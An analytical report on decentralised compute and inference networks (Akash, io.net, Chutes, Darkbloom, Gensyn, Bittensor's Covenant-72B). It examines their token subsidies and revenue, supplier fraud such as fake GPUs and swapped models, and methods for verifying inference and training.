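A network of strangers can sell time on a graphics card, or answers from a finished model, far more easily than it can sell joint training. Each rental and each request is a separate job, so a machine that drops out costs nobody else any work. Delay between machines also matters less, because a customer hardly notices an extra tenth of a second, which a joint training run could lose at every step. (A model too large for one card still needs several cards with fast links between them, so suppliers usually run each copy on a single machine.)

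A buyer who rents a graphics card can log in and measure its speed within minutes, and one who asks a model for code can quickly find out whether it works. But the buyer can't see which model wrote the answer, so a provider could cheat by using a different model from the one requested.

### How Akash, Render and io.net pay suppliers

Akash runs a reverse auction, in which a customer posts the hardware required and a maximum price, hardware owners bid for the job, and the customer picks a bid. The tokens that Akash issues go mainly to people who stake to secure its blockchain, so card owners depend mostly on customers for income. In July 2026, *Akash Runs Real AI Compute. AKT Can't Prove It Captures the Value* (Ali, 2026) reported a record $5 million in spending on Akash's computing. That spending had done little for token holders, since the token was still about 94% below its highest price.

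Render began by rendering 3D images and later took on AI work. Customers' payments destroy Render tokens, and the network issues new ones to card owners, an arrangement known as burn-and-mint. Comparing the two amounts shows how much of the owners' pay comes from sales and how much from subsidy. If customers destroy $100 of tokens in a week and card owners receive $250 of new ones, customers have in effect covered 40% of the owners' pay and token holders have covered the rest.

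io.net combines cards from many owners into clusters, and customers choose the type and number they want. Owners earn fees when someone rents their cards, and new tokens for keeping cards available. A card can therefore bring in money without ever having a customer.

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to dozens of model providers, allows a rough comparison of demand. OpenRouter's *Providers* showed these daily volumes around May 1, 2026:

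| Provider | Type | Text tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| Google Vertex | Ordinary cloud | 373.9 billion |
| DeepInfra | Ordinary provider | 111.9 billion |
| Together | Ordinary provider | 31.8 billion |
| Chutes | Token network (Bittensor) | 20.0 billion |
| AkashML | Token network (Akash) | 2.2 billion |
| io.net | Token network | 1.4 billion |

The three token networks in the table handled about 1% of the traffic across all 67 listed providers. This share somewhat understates their business, because OpenRouter doesn't count requests that customers send directly to a provider.

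### io.net's false cards

In early 2024 io.net was preparing to launch its token and had promised some of it to people who connected graphics cards. It relied on software on each participant's machine to identify their cards, so people could increase their reward by making the software report cards that didn't exist.

About 1.8 million fake graphics cards tried to connect to io.net in mid-April, according to its founder, Ahmad Shadid, in The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. Two of the methods were selling virtual cards and using leaked user IDs to make fake machines appear on io.net's public display, according to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*. The network had recently listed more than half a million machines, but io.net counted 120,000 as verified after running tests.

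io.net added firewalls and made machines complete a computing puzzle to prove that their cards were real, as CryptoRank's *Io.net Clears Uncertainty About GPU Metadata* explains. It also sent heavy jobs to the machines it suspected, according to IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*. A machine with no card behind it couldn't finish, and io.net banned it.

These measures also affected honest owners, who had to restart and update their software just as io.net was recording who qualified for the first round of rewards. Active connections fell from 600,000 to 100,000 according to CryptoRank, and to 10,000 according to ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024). Neither figure measures how many fakes io.net removed, because both drops include real machines that had not yet updated. The gap between the half million listed machines and the 120,000 verified ones is a better guide, and suggests that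 about three quarters of the network was false or unverifiable.

io.net's underlying mistake was to pay suppliers just for having cards connected. A customer would have discovered a fake card on the first job, but io.net had far more listed cards than customers, so most fake cards were never rented.

### How Chutes grew

Chutes, Bittensor's subnet 64, is the best test of whether a token network can sell inference. It runs freely available models, such as DeepSeek's, on miners' graphics cards. Developers can switch software written for OpenAI's models to Chutes by changing one web address. Its founding team, Rayon Labs, ran three subnets that together collected 23.7% of all emission, according to Own Your Mind's *Bittensor Subnets*.

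Chutes started in early 2025. By August it had 30,000 paying customers, and in October it served 100 billion text tokens a day and topped OpenRouter's rankings (TAO Daily's *Chutes Breaks $1 Million Revenue Barrier*). It later reached about 160 billion in one day. At the time, token emission could attract machines with Nvidia's H200, a data centre card, for about $0.77 an hour (TAO Daily's *Jon Durbin Explains Chutes’ Next Phase as the GPU Market Tightens*). That supply largely disappeared as cards became scarce.

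Own Your Mind doubts Chutes' figure of 160 billion tokens a day, because its traffic on OpenRouter peaked at about 42 billion text tokens a day in February 2026. The two numbers could both be right if most customers came to Chutes directly, and Chutes' own accounts suggest they did. It served about 9.8 million text tokens per dollar of revenue in early February and 7.1 million by mid-March. At those rates, February's revenue of $464,000 implies 120 to 160 billion text tokens a day. But the revenue and token figures all come from Chutes, so this shows only that they are consistent with one another.

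Chutes' revenue stopped growing early. It was running at about $6 million a year by the start of October 2025, according to TAO Daily's *From $0 to $6M, Chutes Achieves Explosive Revenue Growth*. DefiLlama, a site that tracks the finances of cryptocurrency projects, lists monthly revenue of $441,000 to $495,000 between January and May 2026, then about $380,000 a month from June to August. Meanwhile, the market grew rapidly, with spending by paying customers on OpenRouter rising 8.4-fold between early January and late November, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026).

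Some of Chutes' revenue also came from other Bittensor subnets. Affine supplied about 10% of the revenue, according to TAO Daily's *Full Recap of Chutes’ NS*, and several other subnets were customers. If those subnets pay Chutes out of emission, that part of its revenue is an indirect subsidy.

### How much of the bill customers paid

In March 2026 the research firm Pine Analytics estimated that Chutes received 14.4% of Bittensor's emission, or 518 TAO a day. At that month's price, this was worth about $142,000 a day, or $52 million a year. Pine estimated Chutes's annual revenue at $1.3 million to $2.4 million, so by its estimates token holders contributed $22 to $40 for every dollar from customers.

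That ratio is probably too high. DefiLlama lists revenue of $440,545 for March alone, or $5.3 million a year at that rate. Pine also counted all of the subnet's emission, although miners, who supply the cards, usually get only 41% of what a subnet pays out.

| What counts as subsidy | Annual subsidy | Annual revenue | Subsidy per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All emission, Pine's revenue estimate | $52 million | $1.3–2.4 million | $22–40 |
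| All emission, DefiLlama's revenue | $52 million | $5.3 million | about $10 |
| Miners' 41% only, DefiLlama's revenue | $21 million | $5.3 million | about $4 |

The middle row is the better measure of what Chutes cost token holders, because they bear the cost of all emission. The last row is closer to what it cost to run the models. Both figures may be a little high, because TAO Daily's *Chutes Emissions Are at a Post-dTAO Low* reports that Chutes' share of emission had fallen by then. Chutes has said that its revenue covers 30% to 40% of its daily costs.

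Pine also calculated that without emission Chutes would have to charge about $1.41 per million text tokens to break even, compared with the $0.88 that Together charged for Llama 70B. The $1.41 appears to be the whole $142,000 divided by about 100 billion text tokens a day. Counting only the miners' share would give about $0.58, which is below Together's price. But both figures are averages over many models, some much smaller than Llama 70B, so neither shows whether Chutes' miners were more efficient than an ordinary provider.

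A falling token price can make Chutes' business look healthier by reducing the value of miners' pay, even when revenue stays the same. The token traded at $10.83 in late November 2026, about 90% below its June 2025 peak. If miners still received 41% of the 7,200 new subnet tokens issued each day, their pay was worth about $32,000 a day, and August's average revenue of $12,500 a day would have covered 39% of it. A month earlier, when the token was worth about $16.70, the same revenue would have covered a quarter.

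### What happened when free use ended

For almost a year, Chutes gave early users 200 free requests a day. In February 2026, *Community Announcement* (Agar, 2026) called this unsustainable and set March 15 as the last day. Subscriptions were losing money too, because they limited the number of requests but not their length. One customer on the $20 plan had used $6,488 worth of computing in 30 days. Chutes capped each subscriber's usage at five times the value of the subscription, a limit it expected to affect about 15% of users.

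Over six weeks the volume of text tokens fell by 45% and revenue by a quarter, according to Agar (2026), in *From Volume to Value*. The largest items that Chutes lost or cut were:

- about 20 billion text tokens a day from a free service on OpenRouter, which the German company TNG had sponsored and which ended on schedule
- about 10 billion a day from some 11,000 free users, who cost about $6 each per month
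- about 10 billion a day from a privately hosted model that cost $9 to run for every dollar it earned

Several companies had also been running their business through $20 subscriptions. So a large part of the volume that had made Chutes look like a leading provider came from users who paid nothing or far less than cost. The users who remained brought in 45% more revenue per card, and by July 20 Chutes was earning a record $340,000 per trillion text tokens (Agar (2026), in *Last Week in Chutes*), more than three times the rate in early February.

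Agar described the new business as having "no subsidies", but miners were still receiving emission. Revenue recovered in April and May, then fell by about a quarter in June. At the 90-day average price that Chutes reported, July's revenue corresponds to about 44 billion text tokens a day, a little over a quarter of the peak.

Higher prices are unlikely to have helped Chutes. It had advertised itself as often the cheapest provider, but it raised the price of one DeepSeek model from $0.24 per million input tokens and $0.42 per million output tokens to $1.00 for each, according to *Janitor AI Chutes Proxy Got Expensive and What to Use Now*, a guide for chatbot users by Robo Rhythms. In August it charged $0.44 and $1.32 for the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash (Khan (2026), in *Last Week in Chutes*). OpenAI had just cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20 (Woolf (2026),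 in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). These are different models, but a developer looking for cheap text no longer had an obvious reason to start with Chutes.

### Swapped models and stored answers

A miner can run a smaller model than the one billed for, or compress the right one by storing each parameter with fewer bits. Compression lets the model fit on a cheaper card but usually reduces quality somewhat. A miner can also save old answers and reuse them for similar questions. A user with a simple request, such as a soup recipe, probably wouldn't notice any of these changes.

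The most direct check is to repeat the request on another machine with randomness in text generation turned off. But even when both operators are honest, slight differences between their machines can change one word and therefore everything after it, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of cheating.

Checking output statistics is a less strict test. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next text token. The checker runs the miner's finished answer through the genuine model and counts how often the miner's text token was the one the genuine model rated most probable. This takes much less time than generating a new answer, because a model can process existing text all at once but has to generate new text one token at a time.

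Suppose rounding makes an honest machine depart from the most likely text token 0.5% of the time, and a compressed model departs from it 3% of the time. In an answer of 40 text tokens, both will usually depart at most twice, so the checker can't tell them apart. Over 1,000 text tokens, the honest machine will depart about 5 times and the compressed model about 30. The checker therefore has to pool many answers from the same miner. The checks must also look like ordinary requests, or a miner could run the genuine model only for them. They must include new questions to catch miners who return stored answers.

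Secure hardware is meant to prevent the swap rather than detect it. The processor isolates a program so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter it, and signs a certificate stating which code is running. Chutes' *Confidential Compute for AI Inference* presents this as necessary when miners are anonymous, and by August 2026 all of Chutes' models ran this way. The isolation also hides customers' prompts from the miner.

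The certificate is reliable only if the server is configured correctly and the approved software is secure. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes failures at two other providers that November. At Phala, which runs all its models in secure hardware, the breached server was in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. OpenRouter, which had sent Phala most of its traffic, sent it nothing after November 11. At NEAR AI, the hardware worked as intended, but an attacker used flaws in the approved software to run malicious code. Both failures endangered customers' privacy. There is no sign that anyone swapped a model, but someone who wanted to could look for similar weaknesses.

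Someone also has to check that the certificate matches the right code. In July, Chutes was still building tools to let outsiders work out what a correct certificate should contain. Until those tools are ready, customers have to trust the values Chutes publishes, even though the system is meant to replace trust.

### What an idle Mac earns

Darkbloom, a network run by Eigen Labs, sends inference requests to Apple computers in people's homes and offices. It charges about half the usual price, and owners keep all the inference revenue during its trial period, according to Darkbloom's *Cost-Efficient Private AI Inference on Verified Macs*. Owners' inference earnings are therefore a fairly direct measure of what customers will pay to use these computers.

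Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference* reported that those earnings had dropped to $1.23 a day by October 2026, or about $450 a year before electricity. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a Mac that draws 100 watts around the clock would use up a third of that. Darkbloom's *The compute grid powered by people* lists a price of $0.07 per million text tokens written by the model GPT-OSS 20B. To earn $1.23 a day from writing alone, a Mac would have to produce about 200 text tokens every second, all day.

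Darkbloom warned owners to expect less. The average price of Anthropic's text tokens had fallen 77% in under five months, and a researcher at Eigen Labs said the output of an Nvidia cluster had risen about twentyfold in a year. A home computer's owner can't match that without buying new hardware, which defeats the purpose of using an idle machine. OpenRouter had also begun to favour fast providers over cheap ones. Pearl had briefly paid the owner of a top gaming card more than 25 times as much a day, but in newly issued coins.

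### Ordinary cloud services with a token

Mafrur argues that many AI token platforms copy ordinary services and add a token for payments and voting. This fits what Chutes offers customers well. Chutes sells models that other companies also sell, through the same kind of connection, and charges by the text token. In August it acknowledged that its network had to "evolve beyond one operating company" and proposed a federation of service providers in different countries. Its private inference is no longer distinctive either, since OpenAI said in November that it was testing its own.

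The charge is less fair to what the token does for suppliers. Within a year of starting, Chutes used token emissions to assemble enough data centre cards to serve 100 billion text tokens a day, without buying the cards. Ordinary start-ups also sell below cost while they look for customers, and their investors cover the loss. Chutes' token holders covered its losses in a similar way, though they had no shares in the company. But most of the volume the subsidy bought later disappeared, and paying customers did not replace it.

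Lium, a Bittensor subnet that rents out graphics cards, may be a better counterexample. Its supporters say that its rental income exceeds its emission, which would make it the only subnet known to cover its emission with revenue, but Own Your Mind treats this claim as unverified.

The largest buyers have shown little need for a token. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Where AI meets blockchain*, several companies that once relied on Bitcoin mining now sell computing capacity to AI companies under ordinary contracts, including a $9.7 billion contract between IREN and Microsoft. These sellers chose to be paid in dollars, although they knew tokens well and already had the electricity and sites.

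## Gensyn and the problem of checking someone else's training

A customer who pays a stranger to train a model gets back a file of parameters and can't tell from it whether the trainer finished the job or stopped halfway. The customer can test the model, but a poor score might also result from bad data. Repeating the whole job would settle the question but double the computation.

Gensyn, which Ben Fielding and Harry Grieve founded in 2020, set out to create a market where strangers could sell model training. Gensyn's *Litepaper* (2022) explains why repeating a training job isn't enough to verify it. Whoever repeats the job is also a stranger, so someone else has to check their work, and so on without end. Customers could repeat the job themselves, but those with enough computers to do so wouldn't need to hire anyone.

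### Why two honest runs differ

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000 + 0.4, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000, and the second 0.4 is lost the same way. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. Graphics cards divide long sums among many small processors, and different cards divide them differently.

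Training magnifies these differences because each step starts from the result of the last. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) measured this by training ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, twice from the same starting parameters, on the same data in the same order. After one step, the gap between the two copies was about 0.1% of the typical gap between two independently trained models. After 78,000 steps, it was about 95%. Software settings meant to make training repeatable cut that to 57%, but they slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point. The settings didn't help with a larger network.

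Comparing two finished models therefore gives almost no evidence of whether either trainer was honest. A useful check has to compare short stretches of training, before the differences build up.

### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

Jia and colleagues proposed such a check, which they called proof-of-learning. It works as follows:

1. The trainer saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every so many steps, and records which examples and settings each step used.
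2. The verifier measures how much the parameters changed between each checkpoint and the next, and picks the largest changes in each pass through the data.
3. For each of those, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the steps and accepts the result if it is close enough to the later checkpoint.

Honest training tends to change a model's weights gradually, so checking the largest changes is most likely to expose a forger who skipped some work. ResNet-20 took 390 training steps for each pass through its data. If the trainer saves a checkpoint every 39 steps and the verifier repeats one interval between checkpoints per pass, the verifier does a tenth of the trainer's work.

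Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computing as training the model. Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported forgeries that took significantly less. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included several of the method's inventors, found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that a verifier could defeat those forgeries by changing the settings. They then produced forgeries that worked across settings and took a fraction of the computing the earlier ones needed.

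Fang and colleagues traced the weakness to the method's tolerance for small differences and its checking of only some steps, the two features that make it practical. They also found a stricter tolerance rule that stopped every attack then known, but concluded that nobody could prove any version secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

Gensyn nevertheless chose proof-of-learning as the basis of its market in February 2022, six months after the first forgeries appeared. It added safeguards and divided the work among four roles. Submitters would pay for training, solvers would do it, and verifiers would repeat parts of it. Whistleblowers would check the verifiers and collect a reward for exposing a false report. The network would occasionally plant an error and pay a jackpot to whoever found it, so that whistleblowers had a reason to keep looking. Gensyn has since marked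 this design as out of date, and its later method requires the repeated work to match the original exactly.

### How Verde finds the first wrong step

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Gensyn's researchers, adapts a cryptographic method called refereed delegation. The customer gives the same job to two trainers and accepts the result if their models are identical. If the models differ, a referee with little computing power works out which trainer is wrong. The referee can be the customer or, in principle, a program on a blockchain.

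The two trainers start from the same model and end with different ones, so there must be a first step at which their models differ. Each trainer sends the referee hashes of its model at various steps. A hash is only a few bytes long, but it changes completely if even the last digit of one parameter is different.

In the original version of refereed delegation, by Canetti and two co-authors, the referee finds the step by repeated halving. For a job of 10,000 steps, the referee first compares the hashes after step 5,000. If they match, the trainers parted in the second half, and if not, in the first. The next comparison leaves 2,500 steps, then 1,250, then 625, and after 14 rounds only one step remains. (Fourteen halvings are enough for up to 2¹⁴, or 16,384, steps.)

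Verde uses fewer rounds with more hashes in each, because sending 100 hashes takes little more work than sending one. Suppose the trainers' results first differ at step 6,217. In the first round, they send a hash for every hundredth step, and the hashes match at step 6,200 but not at 6,300. They then re-run those 100 steps, which are 1% of the job, and send a hash for each. These hashes match after step 6,216 and differ after step 6,217.

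This also saves a lot of hashing time. In Gensyn's test, hashing the full state of a model with eight billion parameters took about 15 seconds. Doing that after all 10,000 steps would take almost 42 hours, while the 200 hashes in the example take 50 minutes. But each trainer has to store 100 checkpoints, or about 3.2 terabytes for the parameters alone.

Repeating even one step of a large model may be too much for the referee, so Verde narrows the dispute further. A training step consists of many operations in a known order. Each trainer sends a list of the operations with hashes of their inputs and outputs. The hash that the trainer already gave for the step covers this list, so it's too late to change the story. The referee finds the first entry that differs and deals with it in one of three ways:

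- If the trainers list different operations, the referee looks up the right one in the customer's description of the model.
- If they list different inputs, the referee traces the input back to an earlier entry or checkpoint on which they agreed.
- If they list the same inputs but different outputs, the referee recomputes that one operation.

Recomputing one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Cryptographic proofs would remove the need for a second trainer, but Arun and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a network with 125 million parameters. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take more than three months.

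### Adding in a fixed order

Because Verde compares hashes, it treats a rounding difference in the last digit as fraud. Two honest trainers with different graphics cards would end up in dispute, and the referee would find against one of them. Gensyn therefore wrote RepOps, a library of operations that give identical results on different cards.

Each number in the product of two matrices is a sum of many smaller products. RepOps lets a card work on many of these sums at once, but it always adds the terms within each sum in the same order. Small jobs suffer most, because they leave much of the card with nothing to do. Arun and colleagues measured how much extra time RepOps took compared with the standard software:

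| Model | Parameters | Nvidia card | Extra time, inference | Extra time, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66 million | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | A100 (40 GB) | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-1B | 1 billion | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B | 1 billion | A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B | 8 billion | A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The customer pays two trainers, and this slowdown affects both. In the best case for training, Llama-1B on an A100, the customer pays for 3.3 times the computing of one ordinary run. On the smaller T4, the multiple is 9.5.

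Gensyn's litepaper had predicted a price of about $0.40 an hour for a card like Nvidia's V100, 80% below Amazon's price, which implies that Amazon charged about $2. If card owners accept $0.40, two trainers would cost $1.34 for each hour of ordinary work with the A100's slowdown, and $3.79 with the T4's. The comparison is rough because these slowdowns come from other cards, but it shows that checking can use up most or all of the savings from cheap hardware.

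A customer with many jobs could repeat a random sample instead of all of them, and Arun and colleagues suggest occasional audits as one use for Verde. The slowdown would remain, because a trainer has to use RepOps on every job that might be checked. If the customer repeats one job in five, the total computing in the A100 example is still twice the ordinary amount.

RepOps also had two limits in 2025 that ruled out most large training runs. It handled only 32-bit numbers, although developers commonly use 16-bit numbers to save memory and time. And it guaranteed identical results only when the whole job ran on one card. Gensyn's test cards didn't have enough memory to train Llama-8B in full at 32 bits.

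Gensyn has since made good progress on inference. According to Gensyn, its Reproducible Execution Environment (REE) can run models of up to 72 billion parameters and spread them over several cards in one machine. Gensyn's *Introducing REE* describes how each run produces a receipt that ties the answer to the model, prompt and settings, and anyone can repeat the run to check it. That would help buyers of inference who worry about swapped models and stored answers. But a software update can change the last digits of a result, so some older receipts may not match under the newest version. Parts of REE are also proprietary, so people who check a receipt still have to trust code that Gensyn controls.

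### The assumption of one honest trainer

Verde guarantees the right result if at least one trainer is honest, which is a much weaker requirement than the honest majority that a vote needs.

If all the trainers cheat, the customer gets a false result. The referee settles a dispute between different false models by accepting one of them, and no dispute starts if the trainers all return the same false model.

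A Sybil attack is the easiest way to bring this about. Suppose one operator controls 30% of the machines on a network under many names, and the network picks two trainers at random for each job. Both will belong to that operator 9% of the time. The operator can see when this happens, cheat only on those jobs and do the rest honestly, so even a large deposit is never at risk. Hiring a third trainer lowers the figure to 2.7% but raises the customer's bill by half.

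Arun and colleagues acknowledge that Verde needs a good supply of independent trainers. They left several practical problems for later, including how to pay trainers for the extra work of a dispute and how to run the referee on Ethereum, which has no built-in support for the kind of numbers neural networks use.

Verde also requires a job that two people can repeat exactly. That suits a customer who orders a fixed training run, but not a crowd working on one model with whatever machines and data they have. (Bittensor's later training project instead scored each contribution by how much it improved the model.)

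### Training many small models in a swarm

RL Swarm, Gensyn's main public experiment with training, avoided the problem of checking a shared model by having each participant train their own model. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training makes its successful answers more likely. According to Gensyn's *rl swarm*, the software ran on graphics cards from the RTX 3090 upwards, or on an ordinary processor with 32 gigabytes of memory.

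*Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called SAPO. In each round, a computer (or node) gives its model a few puzzles, such as arithmetic or logic questions, and the model writes several answers to each. The node then shares the puzzles and answers with other nodes, takes some of theirs and trains its model on the mixture. The nodes exchange only text, so they don't need fast connections or even the same model. But SAPO doesn't combine their computing power to train a model too large for any single node.

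Amico and colleagues tested SAPO on eight copies of Qwen2.5, a language model, each with half a billion parameters. Every copy trained for 2,000 rounds on eight puzzles per round, and the researchers varied how many came from other copies. They added up the rewards for correct answers over the whole run:

| Puzzles from the copy itself | Puzzles from other copies | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 562 |
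| 6 | 2 | 854 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093 |
| 2 | 6 | 946 |

Training on an even mixture of a model's own answers and others' earned 94% more reward than training alone, even though each copy wrote only half as many answers. When three quarters of the answers came from others, the models repeatedly learned and then forgot. Amico and colleagues suggest that good models were picking up bad answers from weaker ones, and that too few fresh answers were entering the pool.

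The 94% figure measures rewards collected during training, so it partly reflects how early the models improved and doesn't mean that the finished models were 94% better. The sharing models could also discard answers that were no use for training and choose replacements from the pool, while the models training alone had to use all their own answers. A comparison that let both groups filter their answers would show how much of the gain came from sharing itself.

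The results were weaker outside the laboratory. Thousands of volunteers ran the software on their own machines, and a judge program that Gensyn controlled sent their models test questions. The small Qwen2.5 models did better in the swarm than alone, but only after about 175 rounds. Qwen3, a stronger model with 0.6 billion parameters, did about equally well either way. Amico and colleagues think better filtering might help stronger models, since nodes in the public swarm picked shared answers at random. They left open how to handle participants who deliberately share bad answers, which would matter a great deal once the swarm paid money.

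### Two million models, or 230,000

RL Swarm ran on Gensyn's testnet, a trial version of its blockchain whose tokens had no value. In December 2025, when Gensyn announced its token sale, it said the testnet had more than 165,000 users and had trained more than two million AI models. In a profile of Gensyn dated May 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance (2026) reported more than 230,000 "AI model trainings". Gensyn's figure is almost nine times Binance's, and neither source defines what it counted. Two million models would mean about 12 per user, so Gensyn may have counted every short or restarted session.

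Participants also had a financial reason to run the free software on computers they already owned, whether or not they wanted a model. RL Swarm's instructions included a note for anyone who cared about "on-chain participation" to read the rules on identities first, and Binance lists 2% of all Gensyn tokens, or 200 million, as testnet rewards. The December sale raised $11.7 million. If that sale accounts for the 3% of tokens that Binance lists as sold to the public, buyers paid about 4 cents each, and the testnet rewards were worth about $8 million, or an average of $47 per user.

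These figures are therefore good evidence that Gensyn's software could run on a wide range of home computers, but poor evidence of demand for training. They also don't show how many people took part, because anyone hoping for tokens had a reason to register more than once, as io.net's fake graphics cards had shown in 2024.

### The token sale and a market for predictions

Gensyn had plenty of money to build the market it had promised. It raised more than $78 million, including $43 million in a 2023 round led by the investment firm a16z crypto, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026). A smaller round in October 2025 valued the network at $1 billion, counting all the tokens it would ever have. Buyers in the December token sale committed $16.14 million, of which $11.7 million remained after refunds.

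Gensyn's mainnet opened on April 22, 2026, according to Binance, and its token began trading a week later. However, The Block reported on the day that the mainnet was still expected "in the coming weeks". The supply is fixed at 10 billion tokens, so Gensyn can hand out tokens it has set aside, but it can't keep paying suppliers with new ones as Bittensor does.

The first application on the mainnet was Delphi, a market where people bet on future events and AI models decide who won. Delphi had started on the testnet in December 2025 as a market where people bet on which AI model would do best at a set task, with another model as judge, according to Gensyn's *What is Delphi?* Gensyn's *Introducing Delphi* said that Verde would secure the judging. By the launch in April, Delphi had broadened to other subjects. A sports market on the testnet had attracted more than 87,000 traders and $4.88 million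 in bets, although those bets used test tokens.

The person who creates a market on Delphi chooses the AI model that will settle it, and nobody can change it afterwards. Anyone can use REE to repeat the decision and confirm that the model gave that answer. This is a sensible use of Gensyn's technology, because a single decision takes little computing and people with money at stake have a reason to check it. But the check can't establish that the answer is true, because if the model misreads the evidence, REE will reproduce the same mistake on every machine.

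Creators earn 1.5% of all the money traded in a market that settles successfully, and the network takes another 0.5%, which it uses to buy Gensyn tokens and destroy some of them. At launch, anyone could trade, but only people Gensyn had invited could create markets.

Fielding told The Block that, in the long term, markets like Delphi would be "the driver for autonomous machine learning". In his account, AI models will trade on the information they have, and the prospect of profit will give them a reason to pay for graphics cards, data and further training. Gensyn (2026) adds that the trades are public, so any AI model can learn from them.

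The plan is coherent, since a market for training needs buyers and Delphi might create some. But the connection is indirect, because a trader who wants a better model can train it on a rented machine from any cloud provider, without paying for a second trainer or slower arithmetic. Delphi's fees wouldn't buy much training either. If the network spent its whole 0.5% on training, $200 million of trades would pay for $1 million of it.

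There is no sign that customers could buy training from strangers on Gensyn by December 2026. Binance's profile says that the network "supports open training of models", but its roadmap listed "auditable training" as a product still to be built, with a target of the third quarter of 2026. In late November, Gensyn's documentation listed tools for running models, sending messages between AI agents and trading on Delphi, but none for buying or selling training. Gensyn had moved RL Swarm to an archive of discontinued testnet products, with a note that "no official swarms are running at this time".

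## How Bittensor participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model

Strangers on Bittensor's subnet 3 trained one large language model together, whereas each participant in Gensyn's swarm trained a separate small model. The run began on September 12, 2025, and the company behind it, Covenant AI (formerly Templar), published the resulting model, Covenant-72B, in March 2026. The run relied on SparseLoCo, which reduces the data that participants have to exchange, and Gauntlet, which determines whose work to use and how much to pay for it.

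### Why the machines can't share every step

Slow connections had ruled out shared training on Golem, and larger models make the problem worse. Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters. If every machine shared its corrections to those parameters after each step, it would have to upload 145 gigabytes each time. That would take almost three hours at 110 megabits per second, compared with about 40 seconds of computing per step. Over the run's roughly 186,000 steps, the uploads alone would have taken more than 60 years. Data centres avoid this problem by using connections thousands of times faster.

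One remedy is to send only the most important part of each correction. Templar's early runs did this with a method called DeMo, which can shrink the data up to 500 times. But Templar's *CCLoco* explains that the machines still had to stop to communicate so often that communicating could take as long as computing.

DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets machines upload less often. Each machine takes many steps alone and then sends the total change in its parameters, called a pseudo-gradient. Each upload is still as big as the correction from a single step. With 30 steps between uploads, machines on the connection above would spend almost three hours uploading for every 20 minutes of computing.

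### One round of SparseLoCo

SparseLoCo combines the two remedies. With the settings used for Covenant-72B, a round goes as follows:

1. Every participant starts with the same parameters, θ, and trains alone for 30 steps. Each step covers 192 passages of 2,048 text tokens.
2. Participant r subtracts its new parameters from the old ones to get its pseudo-gradient: Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ.
3. It adds the remainder, eᵣ, that it did not send in earlier rounds, reduced by 5%. The total is 0.95eᵣ + Δᵣ.
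4. It divides this total into blocks of 4,096 values, keeps the 64 values in each block that are furthest from zero, and rounds each of them to one of four levels. It uploads the result: uᵣ = Round(Top64(0.95eᵣ + Δᵣ)).
5. It carries everything else forward: new eᵣ = 0.95eᵣ + Δᵣ − uᵣ.
6. Every participant downloads the selected uploads, averages them and updates the model: new θ = θ − α × (u₁ + … + u_R) ÷ R. Here R is the number of contributors, and α, the size of the step, was 1 for most of the run.

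Since all participants do the same arithmetic on the same files, they all begin the next round with the same model.

Each value sent needs 12 bits to identify which of 4,096 positions it came from and 2 bits to identify the level it rounds to. A block therefore needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits, compared with 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits for a full block of 32-bit numbers. The ratio is 146.3, which matches the compression of "more than 146×" that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B*. Compared with 16-bit numbers, which are common in such exchanges, the ratio is 73. Each participant's upload is about two gigabytes.

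Two bits per value are enough because the software calculates the levels from the values it has kept. It sorts those values into four bins and sends the average of each bin along with the data, so the two bits only have to identify one of four averages.

Carrying the remainder forward means that small, persistent changes can eventually be sent. Suppose one parameter changes by 0.03 every round, but only values above 0.10 make the top 64 in its block. Its total grows from 0.03 to 0.059, then to 0.086, and in the fourth round it reaches 0.111 and is sent. That is slightly less than the 0.12 that four changes of 0.03 add up to, because a little is lost along the way.

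### What the compression costs

Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues first tried adding this compression to DiLoCo, with poor results (*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, 2025). DiLoCo uses momentum, so each update repeats part of the earlier ones. They suspect that momentum kept repeating the few large values that got through compression, until these outweighed the rest. SparseLoCo drops the momentum and relies on the remainder, which has a similar effect because it also builds up from past changes.

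They then compared the methods on a model with 512 million parameters, using eight workers and 10 billion text tokens. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo exchanged data every 15 steps, while ordinary training exchanged it at every step.

| Method | Share of values sent | Data in all updates from one worker | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 2,490 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 84 GB | 2.76 |
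| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

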